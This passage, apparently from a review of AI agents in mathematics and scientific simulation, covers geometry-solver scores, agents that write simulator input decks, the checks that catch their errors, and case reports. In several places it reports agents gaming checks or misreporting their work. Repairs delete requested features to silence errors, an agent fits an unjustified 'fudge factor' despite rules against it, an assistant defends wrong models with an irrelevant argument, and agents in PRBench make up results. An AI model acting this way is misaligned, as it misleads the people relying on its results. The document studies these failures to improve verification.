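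Thirty problems are too few to measure that difference well, so Duan and colleagues assembled 409 problems with difficulty ratings. With 2,048 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 64 per cent and random points solved 50 per cent. AlphaGeometry solved 43 per cent, with its search limited to fit the same machine and time. Among the 71 problems rated from 4 to 5 on a scale of 7, random points and AlphaGeometry each solved 13 and HAGeo solved 29. Good rules mattered more on these problems than on the easy ones, most of which random points already solved.

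The choice of problems affects the scores even more. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) places both HAGeo and AlphaGeometry2 at gold-medal level, but they were tested on different problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) counts all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including those that the system's formal language cannot express. Of these, AlphaGeometry2 solved 84 per cent and the original AlphaGeometry solved 54 per cent, although the original's published score was 25 of the 30 selected problems, or 83 per cent. AlphaGeometry2 improved the formal language, the engine and the language models together, so the rise from 54 to 84 per cent does not show how much the learned part contributed.

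AlphaGeometry's published score of 25 should have been 24, because one of the proofs it counted was wrong. Duan and colleagues traced the fault to step 9 of the proof for a 2020 problem, which assumed without proof that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming mistake. The error was in the symbolic engine's deduction, not in the language model's suggestion. Because the engine writes out every step, readers could locate the exact fault, but Duan and colleagues reported it almost two years after AlphaGeometry's publication. For HAGeo, they had an IMO gold medallist check the proofs by hand.

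## Experiments with language-model agents that operate simulators

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine has to prove each result, whatever point the language model suggests. An agent that operates a simulator has less protection, because the simulator solves whatever problem the input deck describes, even if that isn't the problem the user posed. Experiments on such agents therefore need to test both whether the simulation runs and whether it matches the request, but many published benchmarks test only the first.

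### One run from request to result

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to simulate water flowing over a downward step in a channel. The engineer wants the reattachment length, the distance from the step to the point where the main flow meets the floor again. The agent uses OpenFOAM, a free fluid-flow simulator.

The agent first has to complete the specification. The request gives no step height or flow speed, so the agent must ask for them or assume them. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports both outcomes for a request to model a cube under compression. A language model immediately wrote a 193-line script for a steel cube 10 millimetres wide, with its base fixed and its top pushed down by 0.5 millimetres, although the request gave none of these details. With a separate stage for completing the specification, the model asked for them instead. One question was whether the base should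 be free to spread sideways, which affects the stresses.

Next, the agent writes the input deck, which in OpenFOAM is a folder of files. *SwarmFoam* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight for a basic case. These files set the starting and boundary values of the velocity and the pressure, the viscosity, the mesh, the time controls, the difference formulas, the solution methods and the order in which to run the programs. The files depend on one another, so OpenFOAM stops with an error if a boundary has one name in the mesh file and another in the velocity file. But if the viscosity is ten times too high, OpenFOAM runs normally and computes the flow of a thicker liquid.

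The agent then runs one program to build the mesh and another to solve the equations. Errors can occur here even if the physical settings are right. For example, the run may end before the eddy behind the step has settled, and OpenFOAM will still report a normal finish.

If the run fails, the agent reads the error log. One mistake can cause several error messages, so SwarmFoam's agents correct the earliest error and leave the later ones, which may disappear with it. The log shows where the software stopped, but the modelling choice at fault may be somewhere else. When the agent edits the deck to try again, it can remove an error message by deleting something the user asked for.

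Finally, the agent extracts the answer from the output, often with a short script it writes itself. In a step-flow study reported in *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), the script that calculated the reattachment length used the wrong sign convention or starting point. The solver's log does not show such a mistake.

Lei and colleagues tracked the faults in 18 runs of their own agent, which operates Abaqus, a program for structural analysis. The agent builds a model in steps and checks each one before going on. It attempted six standard problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 answers were within 10 per cent of the published value. It made 134 revisions across these runs. Of these, 117 addressed faults in the current step, and the other 17 addressed eight faults that had passed the checks on an earlier step.

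Two of those eight faults were conflicts between steps that were each correct alone. One was a mismatch of units that appeared only when the agent extracted the result. By then the agent had built nearly the whole model, and its attempted repair damaged the model and ended the run. The other failed run reported a stress of the right size with the wrong sign. That error passed the software check, the physics check and a review by a more capable language model standing in for a human engineer. The reviewer corrected the agent 27 times across the 18 runs, always about the intended engineering, such as the direction of a load, so the 16 successes include some outside help.

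### Dividing the work between a language model and fixed code

Taverniers and colleagues, whose system operates the underground-flow simulator GEOS, identify four ways in which language models fail when they write or revise decks:

1. The model writes something the simulator cannot accept, such as a reference to an object that does not exist.
2. It combines pieces that are each valid into a setup that is physically inconsistent or differs from the request.
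3. Its repair damages a part that already worked, or removes a requested feature to avoid the failure.
4. An error in the setup goes unnoticed because the simulation completes.

In their system, the language model handles interpretation, chooses how to build the geometry and diagnoses unfamiliar failures. Ordinary code carries out known procedures, sizes the mesh and links the parts of the deck. When the request leaves a value open, the code either applies a default and records it or stops and prompts for one. The code cannot record values that the language model filled in, because the deck does not distinguish them from values in the request.

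The system accepts a simulation only if it finishes and passes every check that applies. A missing measurement also prevents acceptance. The five kinds of check listed earlier catch different errors:

| Check | What it tests | Example of an error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether the deck uses the elements and attributes that GEOS accepts | An obsolete attribute name |
| Admissibility | Whether the values and their combinations are physically and numerically possible | A negative rock density |
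| Input fidelity | Whether the deck matches the request | The wrong injection rate |
| Physics | Whether the computed behaviour obeys the laws that apply | Stored carbon dioxide that differs from the amount injected |
| Output fidelity | Whether the saved results match the request or a reference | Carbon dioxide still accumulating after injection should have stopped |

The main experiment used two problems in storing carbon dioxide underground. In one, a plume of gas rises through a layer of porous rock. In the other, one well injects gas into salty water and another draws fluid out. Taverniers and colleagues tested four versions of the system, adding one component at a time, with ten attempts per problem and version. That made 80 attempts in total:

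| Version | Decks with valid structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation, example decks and written instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Also with code that corrects the deck's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Also with code that calculates the physical setup | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation solved the formatting problem, but none of the resulting simulations were acceptable. The requests called for a starting pressure that increases with depth according to the fluid's density, which has to be calculated. Without code for this calculation, but with the other components in place, all ten plume attempts had the wrong starting pressure and temperature. In nine of the ten well attempts, the well pressures did not have the requested relation to the pressure in the rock, and a pressure check stopped the tenth before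 it ran.

The code that corrects the deck's structure raised acceptance in the complete system, even though the table shows no change when it was added. In a further test, the researchers ran 20 saved decks through the complete system with and without this code. All 20 were accepted with it, and 9 were accepted without it. The calculated well pressures needed supporting entries that the language model had often left out. Adding components one at a time can therefore hide the value of a component that works only together with a later one.

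The 20 successes give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 84 to 100 per cent for the success rate on these two problems. They are weaker evidence about new problems, because Taverniers and colleagues developed the rules partly on the same two. They also ran the system once on a harder problem with three geological faults, which it set up and solved in 10.9 minutes. The total carbon dioxide was within 0.4 kilograms of the requested 60 million kilograms. None of the faults slipped or opened, so the run did not test the behaviour that makes such problems difficult.

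### Repairs and runs that solve the wrong problem

During development, the system once regenerated the whole deck after receiving warnings about an event in it. The new deck produced no warnings, but it no longer contained the event that triggers the solver, so GEOS exited without taking any time steps.

Taverniers and colleagues then limited repairs of existing decks to one small edit at a time, and a fixed program checks each edit before the next run. They tested this by breaking three working decks, for example by deleting a table whose values were in the request. The language model fixed each deck with a single edit, and the system left valid decks unchanged. They chose these three defects because the system already had a way to repair them, so the result does not show how often it would repair an unexpected defect.

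A simulator input deck that runs with the wrong settings can do more harm than one that fails to run. One request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitor the site without injection until day 3,650. The language model wrote decks that injected 5 or 10 kilograms per second and did not stop injecting on schedule. The mass balance was still correct, because the amount stored matched the amount injected. At 5 kilograms per second for the full 3,650 days, the total would be 1.58 billion kilograms, more than six times the 252 million requested. After the researchers added code to build the schedule and checks to compare it with the request, all five new runs followed the requested schedule.

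To find out what the physics checks miss, the researchers planted seven errors in a valid deck, one at a time, and turned off the checks that come before the run. Four of the errors stopped the simulator, and the physics checks caught a fifth. The runs with the other two errors finished and passed the physics checks. One had a negative rock density, but the density check covered only the fluid. The other gave the caprock, which is supposed to keep the gas underground, the same permeability as the storage layer. That value is reasonable for rock in general, so only a layer-by-layer comparison with the request can reveal the mistake. One of the system's fidelity checks accepts a deck if any permeability in it is within a factor of 12 of the requested one, so it would miss this error.

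Numerical settings can cause the same kind of failure. In another test, the researchers made the first time step 1,000 times longer and switched off a safeguard in the nonlinear solver. The run passed all the physics checks, but its results differed from the original results by up to 8.6 per cent.

### A general coding agent with tutorials

Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, asked whether engineering simulations need a specialised system at all. ("CAE" stands for computer-aided engineering.) Many such systems divide the work among several agents, such as a planner, a writer and a reviewer, and tell them to criticise their own work. Shi and Zhang instead used general coding agents, which can edit files, run programs and read the results. They tested four combinations of agent and language model and compared them with the published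 scores of specialised systems:

| Benchmark | Simulator | What counts as success | Specialised system | Best general agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench | OpenFOAM | Computed fields close to those of a reference run | 97 of 110 | 106 of 110 |
| FEABench | COMSOL | One requested number within 10 per cent of the reference | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| MetaOpenFOAM, versions 1 and 2 | OpenFOAM | The run converges | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
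| NL2FOAM | OpenFOAM | The run converges | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| MCP-SIM | FEniCS | The run converges | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

FoamBench is the only one of these benchmarks that compares whole fields, such as the velocity and pressure throughout the fluid, with a reference. The best general agent got perfect scores on the benchmarks that require only convergence, but some of its answers may be wrong. On FoamBench, Shi and Zhang found that checking only whether simulations ran successfully could give a score about 20 percentage points higher than comparing their fields with the reference.

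On FoamBench, the best general agent scored 96.4 per cent and the specialised system 88.2 per cent, a difference of nine cases. The specialised system's score came from an earlier paper that used an older language model, which may explain the difference. This is plausible because the general agents' scores varied by 21 cases, from 85 to 106, even though they all had the same instructions and the same limit on attempts. Shi and Zhang also ran each configuration only once.

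The tests of individual components avoid this problem because they all used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. On FoamBench, the agent solved 89 cases without tutorials, 102 when it could choose to read them, and 106 when it had to. Telling it to criticise its files before running the solver left the score at 106. Tutorials helped less on SimBench, a set of mechanical simulations scored by another language model, where they raised the agent's score from 22 to 25 out of 45 cases.

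The agent solved 79 cases when limited to two OpenFOAM program runs per case and 106 when limited to ten. Shi and Zhang attribute the improvement to the agent repairing its errors, but some cases need more than two programs even if nothing goes wrong, for example to set the starting water level in one part of the mesh. Part of the gain therefore comes from letting the agent run all the programs a case requires.

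FEABench was much harder. The specialised system and the two best general agents each solved 5 of its 15 problems (33.3 per cent). With so few problems, a 95 per cent interval for that success rate runs from about 15 to 58 per cent, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the systems are equally good. The choice of software may also matter. Lei and colleagues tested their Abaqus agent on two FEABench problems and got an answer within 10 per cent in all six runs, though those two may be among the easier problems.

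### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Taverniers and colleagues gave a language model documentation but got no accepted simulations from it, and they needed a large amount of specialised code. Shi and Zhang gave a general agent tutorials and got 106 accepted simulations out of 110. They concluded that engineers should spend their time supplying knowledge instead of building specialised systems. The results are compatible because the two studies gave different problems to different agents.

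FoamBench adapts its cases from OpenFOAM's own tutorials, so for most settings an agent that finds the right tutorial can copy the value it needs. The GEOS problems required values that no example contained, such as the pressure at each depth for a particular fluid. A side test with OpenFOAM in the GEOS study supports this explanation. For simulations of a collapsing dam, a language model with templates from similar cases succeeded in all ten attempts. With only written instructions, it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and adding fixed code raised this to 50 per cent for smooth flow and 60 per cent for turbulent flow.

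A working example is not always enough. The same researchers tried a heat-transfer problem that needs 56 consistent files. Given a complete example with the same layout, the language model typically wrote only about 43, and none of the five attempts ran. When code supplied the missing files, all five ran. A coding agent could have copied the example folder and edited it, which is close to what Shi and Zhang told theirs to do.

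Their agents could also run the simulator, read the errors and try again, while Taverniers and colleagues turned off repair after a failed run in their 80 attempts. Taverniers and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the 106 came from Claude Opus 4.6. More attempts would probably have fixed some of the decks that crashed, but would do less for a wrong starting pressure, because a simulator can run with one and report no error. The agent would need the results of the pressure check, or would have to calculate the pressure itself with a short program. Neither study ran the direct test, which would be to give a general coding agent the GEOS problems under the stricter acceptance rules.

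The studies also define a correct answer differently. FoamBench treats the reference run as correct, so Shi and Zhang told their agent to keep every tutorial setting that the request does not mention. They also told it not to refine the mesh unprompted, because a different mesh would fail the comparison. If the request specifies "uniform" starting conditions, the agent must still keep a tutorial's region of different water depth, because Shi and Zhang took "uniform" to describe only the background. That may be the benchmark's intended meaning, but an engineer who wanted uniform water would get the wrong simulation. The input-fidelity checks in the GEOS system are meant to catch this kind of mismatch.

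The studies largely agree that asking a language model to review a setup is of limited use. Self-criticism had no effect on the FoamBench score. Taverniers and colleagues tested a separate language-model critic on 12 pairs of input decks. One deck in each pair was valid, and the other contradicted the request in a way their fixed checks did not cover. The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only 1 of the 12 valid decks and sent the other 11 for human review. One of its corrections also changed an unrelated setting. The researchers had decided in advance that the critic must approve at least 11 valid decks, so they left it out of their main results.

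### Ready-made checks

A developer can give an agent a program that measures whether a requirement is met, instead of asking a language model for its opinion. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether providing such a program works better than describing the same check in words. Their agents did not operate simulators, but repaired faulty scientific programs from the SciCode benchmark. In one task, the check measured how far a computed wave function was from satisfying its equation and allowed a relative residual of at most 10⁻⁸.

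Both groups of agents used the same language model to repair the same faulty programs, with the same written rules and computing limits. Both could write and run their own tests, but only one group could also call the ready-made checks. That group completed 29 of 30 repairs, and the other completed 26.

This difference is too small to show that the checks helped. The 30 repairs were two attempts at each of 15 tasks. The checks did better than written rules on three tasks, worse on one and equally well on the other 11. If either method were equally likely to do better on each of the four untied tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5 per cent of the time. For the first eight tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 12.5 percentage points in favour of written rules to 43.75 in favour of the checks. In another comparison, covering 12 tasks, each group completed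 13 of 24 repairs.

It is often unclear why the ready-made checks seemed to help. In two of the three tasks that favoured them, the faulty program passed the checks at the start. In one of these two, a molecular simulation, the agents found and fixed the faults with tests they wrote themselves. The checks may have helped indirectly, for example by showing that an edit had not broken something else, or the difference may be due to chance.

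Ning and colleagues also found that checks can be much better at detecting planted faults than real ones. For seven of the tasks, they tested the checks on planted faults, and the checks caught all seven. The same checks detected a fault in only one of the seven faulty programs that the agents were supposed to repair. The checks had been designed for the kinds of faults that were planted, but not for most of the real ones.

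### A judge agent

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, used checks from numerical analysis on a much wider range of problems. One agent turns the user's request into a specification with the equations, boundary conditions, required outputs and tolerance. Before any simulation runs, a judge agent checks that the units agree, that the problem has a unique and stable solution, and that the chosen method converges. Another agent writes and runs the solver. The judge then checks the residual and whether the answer satisfies the conservation laws and stays within physical limits.

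Yang checked 134 cases for silent failures, meaning wrong answers given with no warning. Without the judge, 56 cases (42 per cent) failed this way. The checks before the run reduced this to 8 (6 per cent), and the checks afterwards reduced it to 2 (1.5 per cent). These are not rates to expect in ordinary use, because Yang had used 12 of the cases to design the judge and another 50 were deliberate attempts to defeat it.

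The remaining 72 cases are better evidence because they came from twelve scientists outside the project, who each submitted six problems from their own research, and an independent coordinator collected them all before any ran. The system solved 64 of the 72 with the judge (89 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 95) and 53 per cent without it. Only one of the eight failures was a wrong answer. Two others ran out of memory, and the judge rejected the remaining five, three correctly because they had no well-defined solution and two because the request was ambiguous. The judge wrongly questioned only 6 of the 64 correct answers.

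The two silent failures that remained were close to bifurcations, where a small change in conditions makes new solutions appear. A column, for example, stays straight until the load reaches a critical value and can then bend to either side. The straight shape still satisfies the equations, so a solver can return it with a tiny residual even though a real column would buckle. Yang bounds the total error by multiplying each step's error by the combined sensitivity of the steps after it and adding the results, which extends the formula ε_g + Lε_f to longer chains. Near a bifurcation, the sensitivity grows without limit, so the bound becomes useless.

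The judge also accepted two problems with condition numbers above 10¹². With a condition number that large, a relative residual of 10⁻⁸ allows an error 10,000 times the size of the answer.

All of Yang's error bounds assume that the specification is right, but a language model writes the specification. The model wrote the wrong equations for four of 20 requests designed to mislead it. The paper reports in one place that the judge caught all four errors and in another that it caught 75 per cent. Yang, the sole author, works for the company developing the system and declares this as a significant conflict of interest. Three outside researchers repeated the 12 development problems, but not the 72 that provide the main evidence.

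### Checking pictures of the flow

Some errors are easier to see in a picture than in a list of numbers. In AI CFD Scientist, one agent chooses which quantities to plot and another writes the plotting script. A language model that can read images first checks that the plots are legible, then compares them with the request and the expected flow features. If something looks wrong, the system revises the setup and reruns the case.

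Somasekharan and colleagues tested the image check by planting 16 failures in four simulations that had passed it. It caught all four missing outputs, all four results of the wrong size and all four faults in processing the output, but only two of the four runs that had stopped too early. For those four runs, the researchers had also changed the stopping time in the settings to match, so the pictures could look complete. A check that compares the flow at successive times would suit this error better, because a single picture cannot show whether the flow is still changing.

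As with the checks in *Rules to Tools*, a high score on planted failures may not carry over to the mistakes agents make on their own. The step-flow study provides some evidence from real use. Its image check detected the faulty reattachment length, and the system declined to rank the four turbulence models it was comparing. Two general research agents given the same task and language model ranked their turbulence models without comparing them with measurements.

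The image check does not show whether an improvement will hold in other conditions. The researchers asked AI CFD Scientist to reduce a turbulence model's error in wall friction for flow over a series of hills, measured against a detailed reference simulation. After 44 rounds of changes, it had reduced the error by 7.89 per cent. The winning formula strengthens or weakens turbulence in four patches at fixed positions along the hill. The system chose those positions and strengths using the same reference data it used to score the result, and nobody tested the formula on a hill of another shape. The formula was therefore successfully calibrated to this case, but it is unknown whether it is a better turbulence model.

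## Case reports and incident records from use

Detailed records of a single project can show how an error entered the work, why people accepted it and what exposed it. Benchmark scores, which measure how many runs ended with the right answer, rarely show this. However, records of single projects cannot show how common an error is.

### A newcomer models graphene growth

Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe a project to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Argon, hydrogen and methane flow at low pressure through a tube 60 centimetres long, and a furnace heats the middle to 1,273 kelvin. Methane breaks down on a piece of copper foil and leaves carbon behind, and hydrogen etches some of it away. The researcher who ran the simulations had studied electrical engineering but had no training in fluid mechanics and had never used MOOSE,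 the project's open-source simulator.

The researcher worked with two coding assistants, GPT (through Codex) and Claude (through Claude Code), under three conditions:

- **Direct prompting:** a single request for the complete simulation.
- **Stages without literature:** six stages, each adding one piece of physics.
- **Stages with literature:** the same six stages, plus four instructions taken from published research.

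Direct prompting never produced a simulation that converged. The staged versions added the temperature, the transport of methane, the flow, the effect of heat on the flow, transport in the expanding gas and finally the surface reaction. Each stage had a numerical test, set in advance, which the researcher checked without relying on the assistant's opinion. Both assistants eventually produced working simulations this way, but three serious errors got through at least one stage.

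### The missing density

Let Y be methane's share of the gas by mass, ρ the density of the gas, u its velocity and D the diffusion coefficient. The correct transport equation is:

∂(ρY)/∂t + ∇·(ρuY) = ∇·(ρD∇Y)

The symbol ∇· is the divergence, which measures the net flow out of a small region. Without the literature, both assistants chose a MOOSE component that calculates ∇·(uY) and leaves out the density.

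This makes no difference in a gas of constant density. In the furnace, however, the gas heats from 300 to 1,273 kelvin, so its density falls to about a quarter and its speed rises about fourfold. If the flow is steady and the methane is evenly mixed, the correct term is Y∇·(ρu), which is zero because as much gas leaves each region as enters it. The wrong term is Y∇·u, and ∇·u is about 100 per second where the gas expands, so the simulation loses methane there without any chemical reaction.

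With the wrong term, methane's share fell from 0.002500 to 0.002483 near the copper, a loss of 0.7 per cent where a real reaction would consume it. An attempt to suppress this dip effectively removed advection, and the share in the heated zone then fell to 27 per cent of its inlet value. Both losses looked like real chemistry. Chiang and He's appendix attributes the false 73 per cent loss to the missing density, but their results section shows that it appeared only after the attempted repair.

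Adding the density was difficult because the MOOSE component does not accept one. GPT tried to pass it a density anyway, then wrote a wrapper that still called the same component. In one workaround, Claude combined values from the centres of the mesh cells with flows through their faces, which caused a 4.4 per cent error in the mass balance. The assistants solved the problem by switching to MOOSE's framework for gases of varying density.

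Turning off the surface reaction exposes the error, because methane's share should then be the same everywhere. Chiang and He recommend comparing the inlet with the outlet and rejecting a difference above 0.01 per cent. That comparison could miss the error because the gas cools back to 300 kelvin before it leaves, so the false loss where it expands and the false gain where it contracts can largely cancel. Checking the whole tube is safer. The Stage 5 test already required methane's share to stay constant without a reaction, and the paper does not explain how the error still reached Stage 6.

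### A wrong result defended three times

The next error concerned θ, the fraction of the copper that graphene covers:

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch)/Γ

J_dep is the rate at which carbon deposits, J_etch the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ the amount of carbon in one complete layer. Carbon deposits only on bare copper, so J_dep has to include a factor such as (1 − θ), which slows growth as carbon covers the copper.

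Claude had the instructions from the literature, but its first version left out this factor and the etching. The second version used a fixed methane concentration, mixed up units and applied the reaction at a boundary where it had no effect. The third had an inverted density formula, and coverage reached 98.5 per cent in half a second, whereas published reaction rates implied around 100 seconds.

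Claude defended all three versions by arguing that the Damköhler number was low, meaning that the reaction was slow relative to transport, so the gas composition would hardly change as the gas passed the copper. That was true of this reactor, and the corrected simulation also shows almost no loss of methane. But as long as methane remained plentiful, the composition would hardly change whether the modelled reaction was correct, missing or 200 times too fast, so the argument was no evidence that the model was right. When the researcher questioned the coverage, Claude repeated this argument at greater length. The researcher found the mistakes by checking the equations and code by hand.

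The paper is inconsistent about which mistake sped up the coverage. Its main account attributes the speed-up to the inverted density formula, but another passage says that restoring the (1 − θ) factor fixed the problem, and the appendix says the inverted formula nearly stopped the reaction. The missing factor alone cannot explain a 200-fold difference, because without etching, leaving it out cuts the time to reach 98.5 per cent coverage only to about a quarter.

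The Stage 6 test required coverage between 0 and 1 and a methane balance within 0.3 per cent, and the wrong model met both requirements. A better test divides Γ by J_dep, using published rates, and compares the result with the simulated time. Chiang and He propose an audit if coverage is more than ten times too fast. The test should also catch coverage that is too slow, because GPT twice made errors that almost stopped the reaction and explained the result with the same low Damköhler number.

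### An inlet velocity four times too high

In Stage 3 of the run without literature, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45. The gas was supplied at 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute, a rate based on the volume the gas would fill at atmospheric pressure and 0 °C. At the inlet's temperature of 300 kelvin and about 1/950 of atmospheric pressure, the same flow is about 1,750 cubic centimetres per second. Dividing this by the tube's cross-sectional area of 5.07 square centimetres gives 3.45 metres per second. Chiang and He do not give the cause of the error, but the same calculation with the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin gives 14.6.

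The Stage 3 test required the speed at the centre of the tube to be twice the inlet speed. A simulation with the wrong inlet speed can pass this test because the centre speed rises in proportion. The test also used the wrong factor for this model. A factor of two applies to a round pipe, but the simulation represented a flat, two-dimensional channel, where the factor is 1.5. A correct simulation should therefore have failed the test.

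The wrong speed survived 13 more prompts and came to light in Stage 6. The tests compare as follows:

| Error | What the stage test required | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Density missing from the transport equation | Stage 5: no change in methane without a reaction | The same test, applied throughout the tube |
| Coverage about 200 times too fast | Stage 6: coverage between 0 and 1, and a closed methane balance | Comparing the simulated time with Γ/J_dep |
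| Inlet speed four times too high | Stage 3: speed at the centre twice the inlet speed | Calculating the inlet speed from the gas supply, pressure, temperature and tube area |

Official guidance also recommends testing in stages, but this case shows that the benefit depends on what each test measures.

### From one project to a rate

The instructions from the literature cut the number of prompts from 36 to 9 with GPT and from 16 to 10 with Claude. One of the instructions was to include the density in the transport equation, so part of the reduction came from giving the assistants the answer. The same person ran every condition and classified the failures, and what they learned in one run may have shortened the next. GPT also changed from version 5.4 to 5.5 during the run without literature, two prompts before the wrong inlet speed was found, so the newer model may have helped to find it.

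*FUSION* (2026) describes an assistant that used the wrong convention in an input file for FRESCO, a nuclear physics program, which made every radius 22 per cent too large. FRESCO produced a smooth curve and gave no warning. In *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, agents typically accepted wrong or empty results as valid, and in the worst cases they made results up.

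Estimating a failure rate requires counting both successes and failures over many attempts. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) reports such a count for 220 simulation inputs from each of three language models. Depending on the model, 41 to 60 per cent of the inputs that ran contained at least one confirmed departure from the requested problem, most commonly wrong coefficients and boundary conditions. In another test, where models also had to write down the requirements they found in the request, the rate was 57 to 68 per cent for four models, including GPT-6 Sol, and 30 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra.

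Researchers can also plant errors and count how many an agent reports. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put wrong physics in the written specification, told the agent to follow it exactly, and asked for a log of any discrepancies. An error counted as detected only if the agent called it a defect, named the equation and proposed a correction. This design would work well for the graphene errors because it distinguishes noticing a mistake from only avoiding it.

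### Benign, loud and silent errors

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort them by their effect on the result and by whether anyone would notice. Their system, Paimon, has one agent that plans a simulation and others that each operate a different program. If a user requests a time step of 2 femtoseconds, a wrong choice can have three outcomes:

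| Time step used | Result | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond | The run takes longer, but the physics is still valid | Benign |
| 3 femtoseconds | The run finishes with wrong thermodynamics | Silent |
| 10 femtoseconds | The simulation crashes | Loud |

The right time step depends on the simulation. Paimon's standard procedure for liquid electrolytes begins by giving hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium, which is three times as heavy, and using steps of 2 femtoseconds. It then restores the normal mass and uses steps of 1 femtosecond. Lighter atoms vibrate faster and need shorter steps, so a step that works in the first stage can be too long for the second.

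Park and colleagues first tested the agent that writes scripts for LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program. Every script had valid syntax, but in one task, measuring how far lithium ions move, only 1 of 100 scripts was correct. The instructions were to remove the system's overall momentum. In the failed scripts, the agent used an option that subtracts the average movement of the lithium ions alone, which changes the measurement without warning. When a stronger language model added notes to the relevant page of the LAMMPS manual, the success rate rose to 66 per cent.

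A complete calculation of how fast lithium ions diffuse has five stages and takes about 12 hours on a graphics processor. To test many runs with less computing, Park and colleagues checked each stage and then supplied a stored result for the next. The basic system completed all five stages in 29.7 per cent of runs. This rose to 74.7 per cent when they added reviews by other language models, records of earlier successful runs, and files that describe their own contents. These files removed the errors in passing data between agents, such as one agent misreading another's log and choosing the wrong starting structure.

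A success rate of 74.7 per cent over five stages corresponds to an average of about 94 per cent per stage. A ten-stage workflow with the same reliability per stage would succeed only 56 per cent of the time. In a test with one solvent, giving the models more time to reason raised the five-stage success rate to 90 per cent.

The researchers then ran the full simulations 30 times with Paimon and 30 times with a single agent that had the same instructions and tools:

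| System | Correct, or only benign errors | Silent errors | Loud errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 26 (4 with benign errors) | 4 | 0 |
| Single agent | 17 | 12 | 1 |

The 95 per cent interval for the rate of silent errors is about 5 to 30 per cent for Paimon and 25 to 58 per cent for the single agent. Park and colleagues did not try to find the best single-agent design, so the difference does not show that using several agents is generally better. They also tested complete runs only on this type of calculation.

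In four of Paimon's eight faulty runs, the data fitted a straight line slightly less well than the procedure required, so the agent should have extended the simulation. The researchers classed the error as benign in the three runs where the agent reported the result with a warning, and as silent in the fourth, where it gave no warning.

### How scientists check code written by agents

The graphene researcher had to check results against outside calculations, but an expert can also ask what a number means. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes 57 sessions in which a coding agent wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent compared its results with those of an established program and fixed 10 of the 15 recorded problems without help.

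One of the others looked like a success because it brought the errors in all nine of the program's outputs below 1 per cent. Two outputs had still been wrong by 1 to 2 per cent, so the agent multiplied part of a formula by an adjustable number, searched for the best value between 0 and 1, and chose 0.27. Nguyen's written rules prohibited "fudge factors", but the agent treated the number as an ordinary parameter. When Nguyen asked what 0.27 represented, the agent found no source for it in the theory or the established program. The correct formula took three lines of code and needed no fitted number.

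An earlier problem had taken 33 sessions. The agent kept adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics, and a general request to reconsider the design did not help. It changed its approach only when Nguyen pointed out that galaxies' motions blur the pattern by different amounts in different directions, an effect the design left out. Like the graphene case, this is a single project, but it suggests that expertise still matters when the tests and the agent are both good.

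OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), published in July, collects eight more projects. In it, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues describe how scientists used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software, mostly for genomics. Several teams described their checks and the errors they found:

| Software | How the team checked it | An error the team found |
|---|---|---|
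| MHCflurry, which predicts targets for the immune system | Compared old and new predictions for 315 cases | Different default settings changed the output of networks that looked identical |
| rustar-aligner, which matches RNA fragments to a genome | Compared results for 10,000 fragments with those of STAR, the original program | The agent wrote "greater than or equal to" where STAR uses "greater than" |
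| RustQC, which checks the quality of RNA data | Ran a full analysis with the old tools and again with the new one | The agent accepted small differences in numbers and formatting |
| bayesm, which fits statistical models | Compared averages with the original, then tested the new methods on simulated data | New methods gave plausible but wrong results |

The rustar-aligner team also found errors when using the aligner with other programs. The aligner's results agreed with STAR's for more than 99.8 per cent of the test fragments. But when the team ran it in a complete analysis pipeline, a wrong offset doubled the reported average data quality, and missing fields worsened a later program's estimates of gene activity. The fragment-by-fragment comparison had not covered these parts of the output.

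The checks can be wrong. In HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real genetic data, a faulty test reported an imbalance that did not exist, and the agents responded by changing the program. In another project, svb, an agent wrote tests that passed but did not properly test the code, and the developer caught the errors by reading the code after each change. Only one team, which was speeding up a DNA data simulator called HI.SIM, left the checking almost entirely to the agent. The new version's output had to match the old version's byte for byte.

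OpenAI sells coding agents, both of the report's corresponding authors work there, and three of the eight projects have OpenAI authors. Li and colleagues chose the projects after the work was done and did not reproduce every result, so the report is weak evidence of how often agents succeed or how much time they save. Its detailed error descriptions are more useful, though some of the clearest come from projects that used a competitor's agent, Claude Code. Most projects also had an older program to compare with, which the developer of a new simulation may not have.

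### A catalogue of 150 incidents

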